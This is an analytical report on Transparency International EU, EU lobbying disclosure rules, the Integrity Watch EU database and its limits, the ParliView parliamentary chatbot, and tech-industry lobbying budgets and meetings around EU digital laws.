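# Transparency International EU and tech lobbying on EU AI and digital laws

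## What Transparency International EU is, who funds it and whom it works with

Transparency International EU (TI EU) is the Brussels office of Transparency International, an anti-corruption movement that began in 1993 and has more than 100 national chapters. The office campaigns for stricter rules on lobbying, conflicts of interest and whistleblower protection in the EU institutions. It also runs Integrity Watch EU, a public database of lobbying activity and the financial interests of members of the European Parliament. Technology companies have lobbied hard over the EU's laws on data, online platforms and artificial intelligence, and TI EU is one of several groups that track their contacts with lawmakers.

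### How the EU makes a law, and what its digital laws cover

Lobbyists have a reason to ask for meetings at every stage of EU lawmaking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. Its departments consult outsiders and estimate the likely effects before the commissioners adopt a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council can then each amend the text. In Parliament, a committee appoints one of the 720 elected members (MEPs) as rapporteur to lead the work, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate for them. In the Council, officials from the 27 national governments go through the text before their ministers take a position. Negotiators from all three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings (trilogues), and the law passes if Parliament and Council approve the same wording. Afterwards the Commission often writes guidelines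 and detailed rules.

Much of the tech lobbying in Brussels concerns four laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits how organisations may collect and use personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online platforms to act on illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. The very largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, is a competition law that bars "gatekeeper" companies, for example, from ranking their own products above those of rivals. The AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and requires documentation and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk uses such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties.

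### Lobbying and undue influence

TI EU takes a broad view of lobbying but excludes some supporting work. Transparency International EU's *TI EU 2024 Election Manifesto* (2024) calls for one set of rules for "all actors involved in influencing public policy", which covers charities and trade unions as well as companies. Transparency International EU's *Our accountability* says the office has joined the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations, because it tries to influence EU decisions. When the Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for foreign governments, its draft set apart "ancillary" activity, which supports lobbying without directly influencing its content. Transparency International EU (2024) asked lawmakers to add catering, venue hire, brochure printing and the services of online platforms to the definition as examples.

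TI EU's proposals start from the view that lobbying is an essential part of EU decision-making, as legal scholars at the University of Barcelona describe it in *Lobbying in the EU* (2025). TI EU objects to influence that is hidden, unethical or open only to some. In its manifesto, it blames gaps in the rules for giving foreign and domestic actors room for "undue influence", and asks for common standards and lobby registers in every member state. In an earlier letter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, TI EU and a coalition of lobbying critics called for equal access for everyone who seeks to influence decisions (Freund, 2015, *Joint Letter for a Mandatory EU Lobby Register*).

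This standard is about procedure, so a company meets it by registering, reporting its budget honestly and getting no better access than its opponents, whatever it lobbies for. Openness is fairly easy to check, but balance is much harder because there is no agreed number of meetings that a company or consumer group should get.

### History and structure

The Brussels office opened in January 2008. Its initial aims were to promote lobbying rules, a permanent system for monitoring corruption, more openness about EU spending, and transparent procurement (Transparency International, 2008). The office is an international non-profit association under Belgian law, and its full name is Transparency International Liaison Office to the European Union.

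Transparency International EU (TI EU) is legally separate from the movement's secretariat in Berlin, which is a German association. According to LobbyFacts' *Transparency International (TI)*, a page in a database of EU lobbyists, the secretariat leads international initiatives and supports the national chapters, which fight corruption in their own countries, while TI EU handles relations with the EU institutions. TI EU cooperates most closely with 22 national chapters and two national contact points in EU member states, according to its page *Our mission*.

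TI EU is more closely tied to the Berlin secretariat than its legal form suggests. A General Assembly sets TI EU's priorities, approves its budget and appoints an Executive Board, which appoints the director. TI EU lists the same five people as members of both bodies, so the assembly is hardly an outside check on the board. TI EU's *Annual Accounts and Other Documents* (2024), which covers 2023, lists Daniel Eriksson, chief executive of the Berlin secretariat, as president of the board. TI EU's *Our governance* also lists Cesira d'Aniello, a former secretary-general of the European Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints against EU institutions.

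Carl Dolan was director in 2015, when he signed the letter on the lobby register. Nick Aiossa is now director. He worked in the European Parliament for more than six years before joining TI EU in 2014. According to Transparency International EU's *Nicholas Aiossa*, he coordinated campaigns for the EU's whistleblower directive and led the team that works on ethics rules for the EU institutions. He was previously deputy director, and Green European Journal's *Nicholas Aiossa* lists him under that title beside a January 2023 article.

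### Money and independence

TI EU is small. In 2023 it had the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff and, according to Transparency International EU's *Who supports us*, a budget of around €1.07 million. Transparency International EU puts the 2026 budget at around €1 million and names these current grants:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adessium Foundation | €304,481 | Core support | 2026–27 |
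| KR Foundation | DKK 2,006,443 (about €269,000) | Integrity in EU climate policy | 2025–26 |
| Stiftung Mercator | €240,003 | EU enlargement | 2024–26 |
| European Commission | €145,562 | EU collaboration against corruption | 2025–27 |
| Transparency International Secretariat | €100,000 | Core support | 2026 |
| European Commission | €100,000 | Anti-corruption work in the EU's southern neighbourhood | 2025–27 |
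| Waverly Street Foundation | €96,455 | Corporate capture in climate policy | 2026 |
| Google Charitable Fund | £92,221 | ParliView, on public information about parliament | 2025–26 |
| UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office | €40,009 | Cross-border corruption | 2025–26 |
| Adessium Foundation | €40,000 | Protecting civil society | 2025–26 |
| Open Society Foundations | $60,000 | General support | 2024–26 |

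Some of TI EU's funding has changed since 2023. Its funding list then included five project grants from Open Society Foundations, worth $630,000 in total, and £450,000 in core support over four years from the Sigrid Rausing Charitable Trust, which is no longer listed. TI EU had only €125,501 in reserves at the end of 2023, about two months of staff costs, which left it vulnerable to the loss of any sizeable grant.

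Two of these funders are awkward for a lobbying watchdog. The Commission is the institution that TI EU criticises most often. Spread evenly over three years, its two grants come to about €82,000 a year, or 8% of the budget. Both pay for work on corruption in general, but an earlier grant was more closely tied to monitoring. In 2022–23 the Commission's home affairs department gave €118,400 to roll out the Integrity Watch tool in the EU. Google gives TI EU free advertising through its Ad Grants programme, which is open to registered non-profits generally. The cash grant from the Google Charitable Fund is a more serious concern, because it provides roughly €50,000 a year, around 5% of the budget, from a donor that bears the name of a company whose lobbying TI EU studies.

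TI EU's reply is its funding policy, under which it accepts money from any donor as long as this does not impair its independence or endanger its integrity and reputation. It reviews each source internally beforehand and says that "no donor has any input into our policies". Because these assurances come from the organisation that receives the money, its conduct is better evidence of whether donors influence it.

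In June 2026, while both Commission grants were running, TI EU and three allies demanded that the Commission revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. One of their objections, according to *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), was his seat on a Google Cloud advisory board, which he had suspended but not given up. In October TI EU accused the Commission of courting American and selected business interests while cutting back sustainability law. So neither funder's money has kept TI EU quiet. But published criticism cannot rule out a subtler effect, in which a watchdog picks projects that donors like and leaves others alone.

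### The 2025 dispute over EU money for NGOs

Commission grants to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) became a political fight in 2025. Parliament had already adopted a resolution on the transparency and accountability of EU-funded NGOs in January 2024. The European Commission's *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2024) lists the rapporteur as Markus Pieper, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. By the following spring, NGOs faced the more serious accusation that they had been lobbying on the Commission's behalf. Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations* rejects this as unfounded and criticises MEPs who themselves hold roles in lobby organisations.

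Other NGOs answered in similar terms. European Civic Forum's *Unprecedented Attacks on NGOs in the EU* (2025), an open letter of 7 April, blamed some EPP members and the far-right groups for an attack "fuelled by disinformation". Transparency International EU's *570 organisations join forces to defend civil society*, a later joint statement signed by more than 570 organisations from 40 countries, disputed the critics' account of how NGOs obtain and use EU funds and asked for adequate funding. All of these groups, including TI EU, had an interest in the outcome.

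The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, made a different complaint, that EU funding for NGOs was opaque. TI EU's response, *Setting the record straight* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025), identifies three main criticisms in the auditors' report: the Commission's public database of grants, the Financial Transparency System, is slow to update; it omits the final recipients when money passes through national authorities or other intermediaries; and the EU has no good definition of an NGO.

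She conceded much of this. More frequent updates would help, she wrote, and the missing recipients are a known problem that the EU has promised to fix by 2028. But the gap affects all EU money spent through intermediaries, including money for companies, and she asked why the auditors had examined only NGOs. A better definition of an NGO might separate trade associations from non-commercial groups, but it would not affect who gets a grant, because the Commission does not select projects by NGO status. Her main objection was that the auditors had relied mostly on one database and barely looked at two others, the Funding & Tenders portal and the Transparency Register. Together, the three databases show who received money, for what project, with what results, and which officials the recipient met.

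Much of the dispute is about the word "opaque". Engelbrecht-Bogdanov takes it to mean a deliberate attempt to hide something, and slow updates don't meet that definition. But in the ordinary sense, information that a citizen must piece together from three websites is not very transparent. TI EU has good reason to know this, since it built Integrity Watch EU to make official records easier to use. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov herself proposed linking the databases. TI EU discloses more about its own funding than the register's rules require. According to the Commission, non-commercial registrants must name contributors who give more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. TI EU's 2023 list went down to a grant of €12,000, about 1% of its budget.

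### Allies

Among TI EU's allies, Corporate Europe Observatory's work comes up most often in studies of tech lobbying. The research and campaign group is about 30 years old, and its *Annual Review 2023* (2024) describes its purpose as exposing and challenging corporate privilege in EU policymaking, a more openly political aim than TI EU's demand for equal rules. Its investigations can have consequences. Parliament refused to approve the European Food Safety Agency's budget after the group documented industry ties among the agency's experts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *25 years of CEO* (2022). In 2025 the group complained that MCC Brussels, a think tank with links to Viktor Orbán, had not disclosed its funding. MCC Brussels lost its place on the Transparency Register, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*, but the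 think tank denies wrongdoing.

LobbyControl does similar work from Cologne and Berlin, on German politics as well as the EU. Its entry in the German lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 8,590 members at the end of 2025, all individuals, and membership fees as its largest source of income. It therefore has less reason than TI EU to worry about any single donor. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory run LobbyFacts, a database of lobby spending and meetings, and have produced the most detailed studies of lobbying on the AI Act. TI EU and LobbyControl are allies but do not always agree on tactics. TI EU proposed amendments to the directive on lobbying for foreign governments, whereas LobbyControl wants the German government to reject the present draft.

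The Good Lobby combines research with advocacy training and consulting. It also publicises its partners' findings. For example, *New TI EU report reveals EU courted US and select business interests* (Giufrè, 2026) publicised TI EU's October report on sustainability law.

For years the main coalition of such groups was the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation (ALTER-EU), with more than 200 public interest groups and trade unions. ALTER-EU lists people from Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Friends of the Earth Europe and Greenpeace as its steering committee. TI EU seems never to have joined. The coalition dates from 2005, before the Brussels office existed, and Adéquations' *Liste des membres du collectif Alter EU* (2008) includes Transparency International's German chapter, but not TI EU, among the signatories of the founding statement. A later member list from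 ALTER-EU adds only the Italian chapter. Transparency International EU's *Our Coalitions* lists nine groupings, including People vs Big Tech but not ALTER-EU. When the two worked together, as on the 2015 letter, they signed as separate organisations.

ALTER-EU now appears to be dormant, though it may never have formally closed. In October 2024, the newest item on its publications page was a December 2022 statement, issued with TI EU and The Good Lobby, on the corruption scandal in the European Parliament. LobbyControl, once on ALTER-EU's steering committee, does not list the coalition among its four memberships in 2026.

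The groups now cooperate directly. TI EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby put their names to the complaint about the AI envoy, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment in September 2026 (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). According to Transparency International EU, the Ombudsman had widened the inquiry by November.

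## How EU lobbying is recorded, and what Integrity Watch EU does with the records

Most public knowledge of lobbying in Brussels comes from the Transparency Register, where lobbyists describe themselves, and from the lists that EU officials and MEPs publish of the lobbyists they meet. TI EU has campaigned for years to make both registering and publishing meetings compulsory. By 2026 it had won much of what it wanted on publishing meetings, less on registration, and very little from the Council.

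### From a voluntary list to a condition for meetings

Parliament and the Commission set up their joint register in 2011. It was voluntary, although TI EU wanted one that bound lobbyists by law. One incentive to join was an access badge for Parliament's buildings, according to *One rule for them, one rule for us*, a TI EU study of Parliament (Giménez Bofarull, Hoffmann-Axthelm and colleagues, 2021). But any MEP could still let in an unregistered lobbyist temporarily.

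The first big change came in December 2014, soon after Jean-Claude Juncker became Commission president. Commissioners, their private offices (cabinets) and the directors-general who head Commission departments began publishing the date, place, participants and topic of each bilateral meeting within two weeks, according to the announcement carried by EUbusiness. They also agreed to meet only registered lobbyists, a restriction the EU calls conditionality. The rule binds the officials, so lobbyists who don't register break no law but cannot get a meeting with them.

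TI EU supported these rules and, in its 2015 letter with ALTER-EU, asked Parliament to copy them. Freund and the other signatories also wanted stronger sanctions and a ban on unregistered lobbyists organising events in Parliament. Parliament did not require co-hosts and active guests at events on its premises to register until July 2023, after the Qatargate corruption scandal had broken. An unregistered NGO that featured in the scandal had co-hosted a conference in Parliament in 2022.

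In 2016 the Commission proposed a "mandatory" register that would include the Council. Parliament and TI EU had asked for a law, and more than 75,000 people had signed a petition for TI EU's reforms. The Commission instead chose an agreement between the institutions, which binds them but cannot impose fines on lobbyists. TI EU complained in Freund (2016), *New EU lobbying rules are timid and cosmetic*, that the proposal failed to make the register truly mandatory or extend it properly to the Council, and warned that negotiators might weaken it further.

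According to *TI EU welcomes lobby transparency deal that includes Council* (Teixeira, 2020), Parliament and the Council both rejected the proposal's two central ideas, conditionality and compulsory publication of meetings. Parliament argued that MEPs must be free to speak to anyone. Teixeira replied that MEPs could still have talked to any citizen and approached any organisation themselves, and that the proposal would only have stopped them from accepting requests from unregistered lobbyists. The Council's lawyers argued that the permanent representations, the embassies through which national governments negotiate in Brussels, are not part of the Council and so fall outside its rules.

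While the talks continued, Parliament made a smaller change. From January 2019, it required rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings on the files they handled. Giménez Bofarull and colleagues called this a major step forward, but found that only 44% of MEPs had begun logging meetings.

The institutions reached a deal in December 2020 and signed it in 2021. The deal brought in the Council and adopted the broad definition of lobbying that TI EU wanted. TI EU had also asked all three institutions to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish every meeting on one website linked to the Register. The deal instead let each institution decide which contacts required registration. Teixeira dismissed talk of a "de facto mandatory" register as hype.

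In April 2021 MEPs voted down two amendments that would have made them publish all their meetings and meet only registered lobbyists. By then half of MEPs were publishing meetings, about 15,500 in total. In Transparency International EU's *European Parliament’s failure to tighten lobby rules is scandalous* (2021), Teixeira assumed that the other half were holding just as many in secret. That is probably too high, because MEPs in charge of a file or a committee, whom lobbyists most want to see, already had to publish their meetings. After Qatargate, Parliament adopted the publication rule it had rejected, and since 1 November 2023 all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Parliament still does not require that these lobbyists be registered.

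In December 2024, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the conditionality and publication rules to all managers down to heads of unit. Managers must also publish minutes with the main points raised and the positions expressed. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP who previously worked at TI EU, said the change increased the number of officials covered from around 400 to over 1,500.

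TI EU credits its own and its partners' long-standing advocacy. It had asked for more disclosure, but so had others. In a 2024 audit of the Register, the European Court of Auditors recommended conditionality for directors and above, a threshold one rank higher than the Commission chose. The auditors also wanted the institutions to publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place, but the Commission's decision exempts spontaneous meetings.

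The new rules gave lobbyists a strong reason to register. The Register had 12,771 organisations in October 2024 (Kergueno, *Integrity Watch EU at 10*, 2024) and 17,269 by 27 April 2026, an increase of about 35%. In 2025 alone, 4,112 organisations joined. In *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), TI EU's Raphaël Kergueno attributes this growth largely to the new rules and expects the Register to double by the end of the mandate if growth continues. But many of the newcomers were probably existing lobbyists who had never needed to register, and growth from that group will end once they have all joined.

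### The remaining gaps

MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, as TI EU confirmed in October 2026. They must publish the meeting, but the public learns only the lobbyist's name, not the budget, clients or interests behind it. This matters most with consultancies, because a consultancy's name does not reveal who is paying it.

The Council discloses least. Conditionality covers only the secretary-general and directors-general of its own secretariat, and even they need not publish their meetings. Much of the negotiating happens in the member states' permanent representations. Civil Society Europe's *Analysis of the transparency of the Member States Permanent Representations* (2025) calls their role in preparing Council decisions paramount. National governments have promised only that their ambassador and deputy ambassador will limit meetings with lobbyists to registered ones, and publish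 those meetings, during their country's six-month Council presidency and the six months before it. The promise therefore covers two of the 27 countries at any time. In December 2026 these are Ireland, which holds the presidency, and Lithuania, which is next. The promise does not cover the lower-ranking diplomats who negotiate a law line by line.

The Commission's rules also have a large exemption for lobbyists answering a "direct and specific" request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable on simplifying sustainability law. It did not publish the list of participants, which TI EU obtained 17 months later through a request for documents. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, found that 12 of the 110 organisations on the list were not in the Register. The exemption makes some sense for a technical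 question to a company's engineers, but it is much harder to justify for a meeting that, according to TI EU, replaced a public consultation.

The auditors found that emails and unscheduled phone calls fall outside all three institutions' definitions of a meeting, so these contacts are not publicly recorded.

Enforcement is also weak. The harshest penalty is removal from the Register, with a ban of up to two years. The Register's secretariat removed about 990 organisations a year between 2019 and 2022, mostly because they failed a quality check or did not update their entries. Only six removals followed a complaint and investigation. In Germany, by comparison, an intentional breach of the lobbying law can bring a fine of €50,000.

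None of these gaps had closed by early December 2026, although the institutions were due to review the 2021 agreement by July 2025. A Commission plan from April 2026 on how it prepares laws might widen the exemption's use because, according to Kergueno and colleagues, it sets no registration requirement for closed consultations like the roundtable. On 2 December, national governments agreed their position on the separate directive that would require lobbyists for foreign governments to register, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). The directive still needs Parliament's agreement, and it would not cover a foreign company that lobbies for itself.

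### What Integrity Watch EU collects

TI EU launched Integrity Watch EU in October 2014 with a single dataset, the outside incomes of MEPs. It was the only integrity data that any EU institution published at the time, according to Kergueno. When the Commission began publishing meetings that December, it spread them over more than 90 web pages. TI EU gathered them into one database and pressed the Commission to do the same, which it did in 2022. The site now has four sections, as Integrity Watch EU explains:

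| Dataset | Source | Updated | What Integrity Watch EU does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission meetings | EU Open Data Portal | Daily | Joins each meeting to the lobbyist's Register entry |
| EU lobbyists | Transparency Register, through the EU Open Data Portal | Daily | Makes the entries searchable by interest, spending and connections |
| MEP meetings | Each MEP's page on Parliament's website | Daily | Gathers the meetings into one list, without a link to the Register |
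| MEP incomes | Declaration forms on each MEP's page | Monthly | Collates side jobs and pay |

The site creates one entry for each organisation present at a Commission meeting, so a meeting with three organisations counts as three. This makes sense for measuring access, because all three had contact with the official, but it affects percentages. If a commissioner meets one NGO alone and later sees three companies together, NGOs attended half of the meetings but account for only a quarter of the entries. A joint visit by ten NGOs would skew the figures towards NGOs.

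MEP meetings are hard to match to the Register because Parliament lets MEPs type in the organisation's name, and only slightly more than half use the name in the Register. TI EU itself may appear under its official name, as "Transparency EU" or as "TI Europe". Software treats these as different organisations and cannot reliably attach a country, budget or category to them. A researcher can match names by hand for one MEP, but hardly for all 720. So TI EU can say how many meetings MEPs have published, but not what share were with companies. Its October 2026 report describes the whole database as cross-referenced with the Register, which overstates the matching.

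In 2021, TI EU asked Parliament to fix this by using official names, replacing free text with a menu of legislative files, and linking the databases. Parliament has since made some progress on the files. Its Legislative Observatory, which tracks each law, now lists the meetings that MEPs link to that law.

Recent totals are also provisional because the data is updated daily. On 7 October, TI EU downloaded records of meetings up to 1 October for its October 2026 report. Commission managers have two weeks to publish their meetings, so some from late September were probably missing.

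### What the totals mean

By early April 2025, the site listed 5,813 meetings with the new Commission, which took office in December 2024. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, compared this with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. The total was 2.7 times as high, but the rules now covered almost four times as many officials, and the newly covered managers had to publish their meetings only from 1 January. If the earlier period also began when that Commission took office, in December 2019, it overlapped with the first Covid lockdowns. Kergueno rightly treats the rise as a sign of how many meetings the old rules missed. To find out whether lobbying itself had grown, TI EU would need to compare the same ranks of officials in both periods.

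The same caution applies to Parliament. MEPs logged 63,518 meetings in less than two years of the current term, almost as many as the 64,151 in the whole previous term. For most of that earlier term, only MEPs with certain roles had to publish their meetings.

The April 2026 figures are better evidence about who gets access, because they compare organisations under one set of rules. The Commission had logged 27,523 meetings, and 500 organisations, 3% of the Register, accounted for 47% of them. These organisations averaged about 26 meetings each, while the rest averaged less than one. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because many organisations register for a single issue or for access to Parliament, and those that joined in 2025 had less time to get meetings. But 84 of the 100 organisations with the most meetings represented corporate interests, although companies and business associations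 make up only 47% of the Register.

NGOs account for 27% of registrants but only 16% of meetings, or roughly 0.9 meetings per NGO and 1.8 per other registrant. The figures cannot show whether officials turn NGOs down or NGOs ask less often, because nobody publishes refused requests. Kergueno also notes that access is not the same as impact on legislation.

Kergueno gave no NGO share for the previous mandate, so his data cannot show that the share fell to 16%, and it stayed at 16% for the next year. The press has sometimes read more into the figure than the data support. Trindade Pereira (2025), in *Who has the Commission had meetings with since the beginning of new*, a Euronews article, presented the 16% share as following the EPP's campaign against NGOs using EU grants to lobby.

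### How reliable are the records?

Integrity Watch EU can only be as accurate as the declarations it copies, and Transparency International EU tells users to check findings against the institutions' own websites. Registrants choose for themselves whether to be labelled an "NGO". The World Economic Forum, best known for its gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, calls itself one. Its meeting with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was one of the three she had published by April 2025.

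The country listed for an organisation can also be misleading, because an organisation may give the address of a subsidiary instead of its headquarters. The Register lists Google in Ireland and the Chinese carmaker BYD in the Netherlands, and it shows only six organisations in China. Counts based on registered addresses therefore understate American and Chinese lobbying.

Spending figures are rough because organisations declare their costs in bands. An old LobbyFacts entry for Transparency International puts its 2018 lobbying costs at between €1,000,000 and €1,249,999. If ten organisations declared that band, their total could be anywhere from €10 million to almost €12.5 million. LobbyFacts also warned that the declared costs were extraordinarily high and might be exaggerated, so declarations may overstate spending as well as understate it. Since 2021, non-commercial groups have declared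 their total budget, most of which may have nothing to do with lobbying, while companies still estimate their lobbying costs. Comparing the two figures makes NGOs appear to spend far more on lobbying than they do.

The European Court of Auditors made the most thorough official check. It analysed all 12,653 entries in the Register as of October 2022 and examined 100 in more detail. It found duplicate registrations, missing mandatory data, and incomplete or inconsistent financial figures. The auditors chose the 100 entries because they looked risky, so the sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole Register. In the full analysis, they found that 1,207 of 3,529 NGOs, about a third, said they represented only their own or their members' interests and so did not disclose their funding. Some of these declarations may be correct, but the auditors found no evidence that the secretariat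 had systematically checked the older ones.

The secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022. It checked about 34% of registrants a year, but not in rotation, so some could go unchecked for years. It removed 24% of those it checked between 2019 and 2021, and 14% in 2022, after it began screening new applicants. The auditors recommended checking every registrant at least once every three years. They also wanted the Register's website to offer interactive charts and include MEPs' meetings. Integrity Watch EU tries to do something similar from outside the Register.

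Academic work provides a weaker test of the records. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* has its own dataset of MEP meetings since 2019, which researchers could compare with TI EU's to catch copying errors. But both datasets depend on what MEPs publish, so neither can reveal meetings that MEPs left out. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used language-processing software to find links between MEPs and lobby groups in public texts, then checked the results against retweets and published meetings. The meeting data covered only some MEPs, and there was no independent list of true links. The study was therefore only a partial check on the software, and it did not check the meeting records themselves.

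### ParliView

TI EU's newest tool, ParliView, is a chatbot that answers questions about what MEPs do in Parliament. TI EU built it with University College Dublin and the University of Strathclyde, and presented it in Brussels on 1 October 2026. When a user asks a question in ordinary language, software agents search debate transcripts, minutes, documents and procedural records, and a language model writes an answer with sources that the user can open. Insight Research Ireland Centre's *Using AI to build political transparency* (2025) says ParliView should be particularly useful to first-time voters and will not give voting advice.

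ParliView is also an experiment to learn what makes people trust the tool too much. Researchers can give groups of users different versions, for example with longer answers or less visible sources, and record what they ask and which sources they open (Cunningham, Buckley and colleagues, *ParliView*, 2026). The paper describes the system but reports no results from users.

The Dublin team has also studied a related problem, whether AI summaries treat speakers fairly. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models produced 2,000 summaries. A separate model then tried to reconstruct what every speaker had said from each summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely this matched the original speech. The match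 was poor if a summary left someone out or attributed their view to someone else.

Most models' summaries underrepresented speakers in the middle of a debate, and two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, omitted many of them entirely. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not help. Having them summarise each speech separately, group the points by theme and then write the final summary worked better, but two other biases remained. Speakers of languages other than English fared worse, even when the models worked from official translations, and left-of-centre parties fared better, mainly because the summaries omitted less of what they said.

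These findings are a reason for caution about ParliView, but they don't directly measure its accuracy. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, while ParliView was using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in November 2026. ParliView also retrieves passages to answer a question instead of summarising a whole debate. The obvious next test is to ask it about MEPs from different parties and countries and check how often it omits or misstates their positions.

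## What the records show about tech companies, the AI Act and other digital laws

TI EU found in its studies that business had 75% to 84% of the Commission's published meetings on digital policy. Its figures provide much less information about the AI Act, because TI EU did its main work on tech lobbying before the Commission proposed that law in April 2021. Most of the evidence on the Act, and on the moves since 2025 to loosen it, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

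### TI EU's tech studies

*It's always sunny in Silicon Valley* (Kergueno, 2018) analysed the 4,342 lobby meetings the Commission had published under its two digital portfolios since November 2014. These made up 18% of all its published meetings, far more than any other portfolio. About 82% of the digital meetings were with companies or business associations. Civil society's share rose only from 7% to 10% over the four years.

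Individual companies were unusually prominent in digital policy. In most policy areas European associations had the most meetings, but here only four of the top 20 organisations were trade associations, and the consumer group BEUC was the only NGO. Companies from outside the EU rose from 25% to 50% of the top 20. Kergueno suggested that Europe had produced almost no tech giants, and that European firms may prefer to lobby their own governments. If European firms do prefer this, the Commission's records understate their lobbying more than that of American companies.

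*Deep pockets, open doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), TI EU's largest study of the industry, followed in February 2021. It combined data from the Transparency Register with meetings published by the Commission and MEPs, and with lobbying records from France, Ireland and the UK. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had 540 meetings with the Juncker Commission (2014 to 2019). Google alone had 212. Many of these meetings were not about tech law. Even the companies' main subject, the digital single market (the EU's programme of common rules for the online economy), accounted for only 15% of their meetings.

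Business had 84% of the Juncker Commission's meetings on digital issues and 75% of those in the early part of von der Leyen's first term. Part of this drop probably reflects von der Leyen's decision to split digital policy among three portfolios, one of which, Věra Jourová's, also covered democracy and transparency. Business had only 44% of Jourová's meetings on subjects such as disinformation and AI, and civil society had 39%. Without those meetings, the overall business share would have been around 80%.

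The 2018 and 2021 figures also can't be compared directly. Kergueno had counted 4,342 digital meetings by November 2018, but the 2021 total for the whole Juncker term, which lasted another year, is 3,363. TI EU must have selected or counted the meetings differently.

The five companies also belonged to 66 associations, think tanks and other groups, which had 1,152 meetings with the Juncker Commission. About 460 of these (40%) were on the digital single market, compared with about 80 for the companies themselves. These 460 meetings can't all be counted as lobbying on the companies' behalf, because the 66 groups include a solar power association and the think tank Bruegel, and Kergueno and colleagues acknowledge that such groups may not share the companies' positions.

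In Parliament, the five companies appeared in only 153 of 12,794 published meetings, mostly about the Digital Services Act, AI and electronic evidence. However, 52% of MEPs had published no meetings.

National records partly make up for the lack of data on the Council. Between 2015 and the study's cut-off, the companies filed 235 lobbying reports in Ireland, where several of them have their European headquarters. Of these reports, 36% concerned EU laws or policies, as did about a quarter of the 99 activities the companies declared in France.

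TI EU's later counts are rougher. Kergueno (2022) found in *Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, had had 955 meetings by July 2022, more than anyone else in the Commission. But Breton was also in charge of industrial policy, defence and space, and Kergueno did not count meetings on AI separately. In April 2025 Kergueno found 492 meetings on digital subjects, including the AI Act, among the 5,813 the new Commission had logged.

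That is 8% of the total, compared with about 20% in the 2021 study. The lower share does not mean that digital lobbying had declined, because the Commission stopped categorising meetings by topic in 2024 and Kergueno had to rely on descriptions that mentioned a digital issue. He did not say what share of the 492 meetings were with business lobbyists. His May 2026 analysis gives no new total for digital meetings, but it ranks the digital economy among the five interests that lobbyists most often list in the Register.

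### What tech companies spend

Google was the top corporate spender in Brussels in the 2021 study, declaring a lobbying budget of €5.75 million a year, up 360% since 2014. Apple's budget had grown fivefold to €2 million, while Microsoft's had risen only 17%. These are minimum figures, because TI EU used the bottom of each declared band. They also leave out most payments to outside firms. The five companies paid 26 consultancies and law firms a further €3 million to nearly €8 million a year. Their in-house totals do not automatically include this spending, according to Pearson (2021) in *Transparency International EU report on big tech lobbying in Brussels*.

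Budgets have kept rising. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, gives declared budgets as of May 2026 and the change since 2020, from which the 2020 figures below follow:

| Company | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | €10 million or more |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €8 million |
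| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million |
| Qualcomm | €1.25 million | €4.5 million |

The allies published totals for the tech industry's annual lobbying spending of €151 million in 2025 and €73 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is lower because it covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, while the 2025 figure covers the whole sector. The combined budgets of these top spenders have risen by 57.8% since 2020, without adjusting for inflation, although the number of organisations in the group has not grown.

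The top group accounts for about a fifth of the €381.75 million that the biggest spenders across all industries declare. LobbyControl considered at least 16 of the 189 declarations of €1 million or more implausibly high and seems to have left them out, so these totals depend partly on its judgement. Larger budgets show that companies think lobbying is worth the money. They could also reflect the number of new laws, since a company facing the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act needs more staff in Brussels than it did in 2014, even just to follow what is going on.

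### The AI Act and the code of practice

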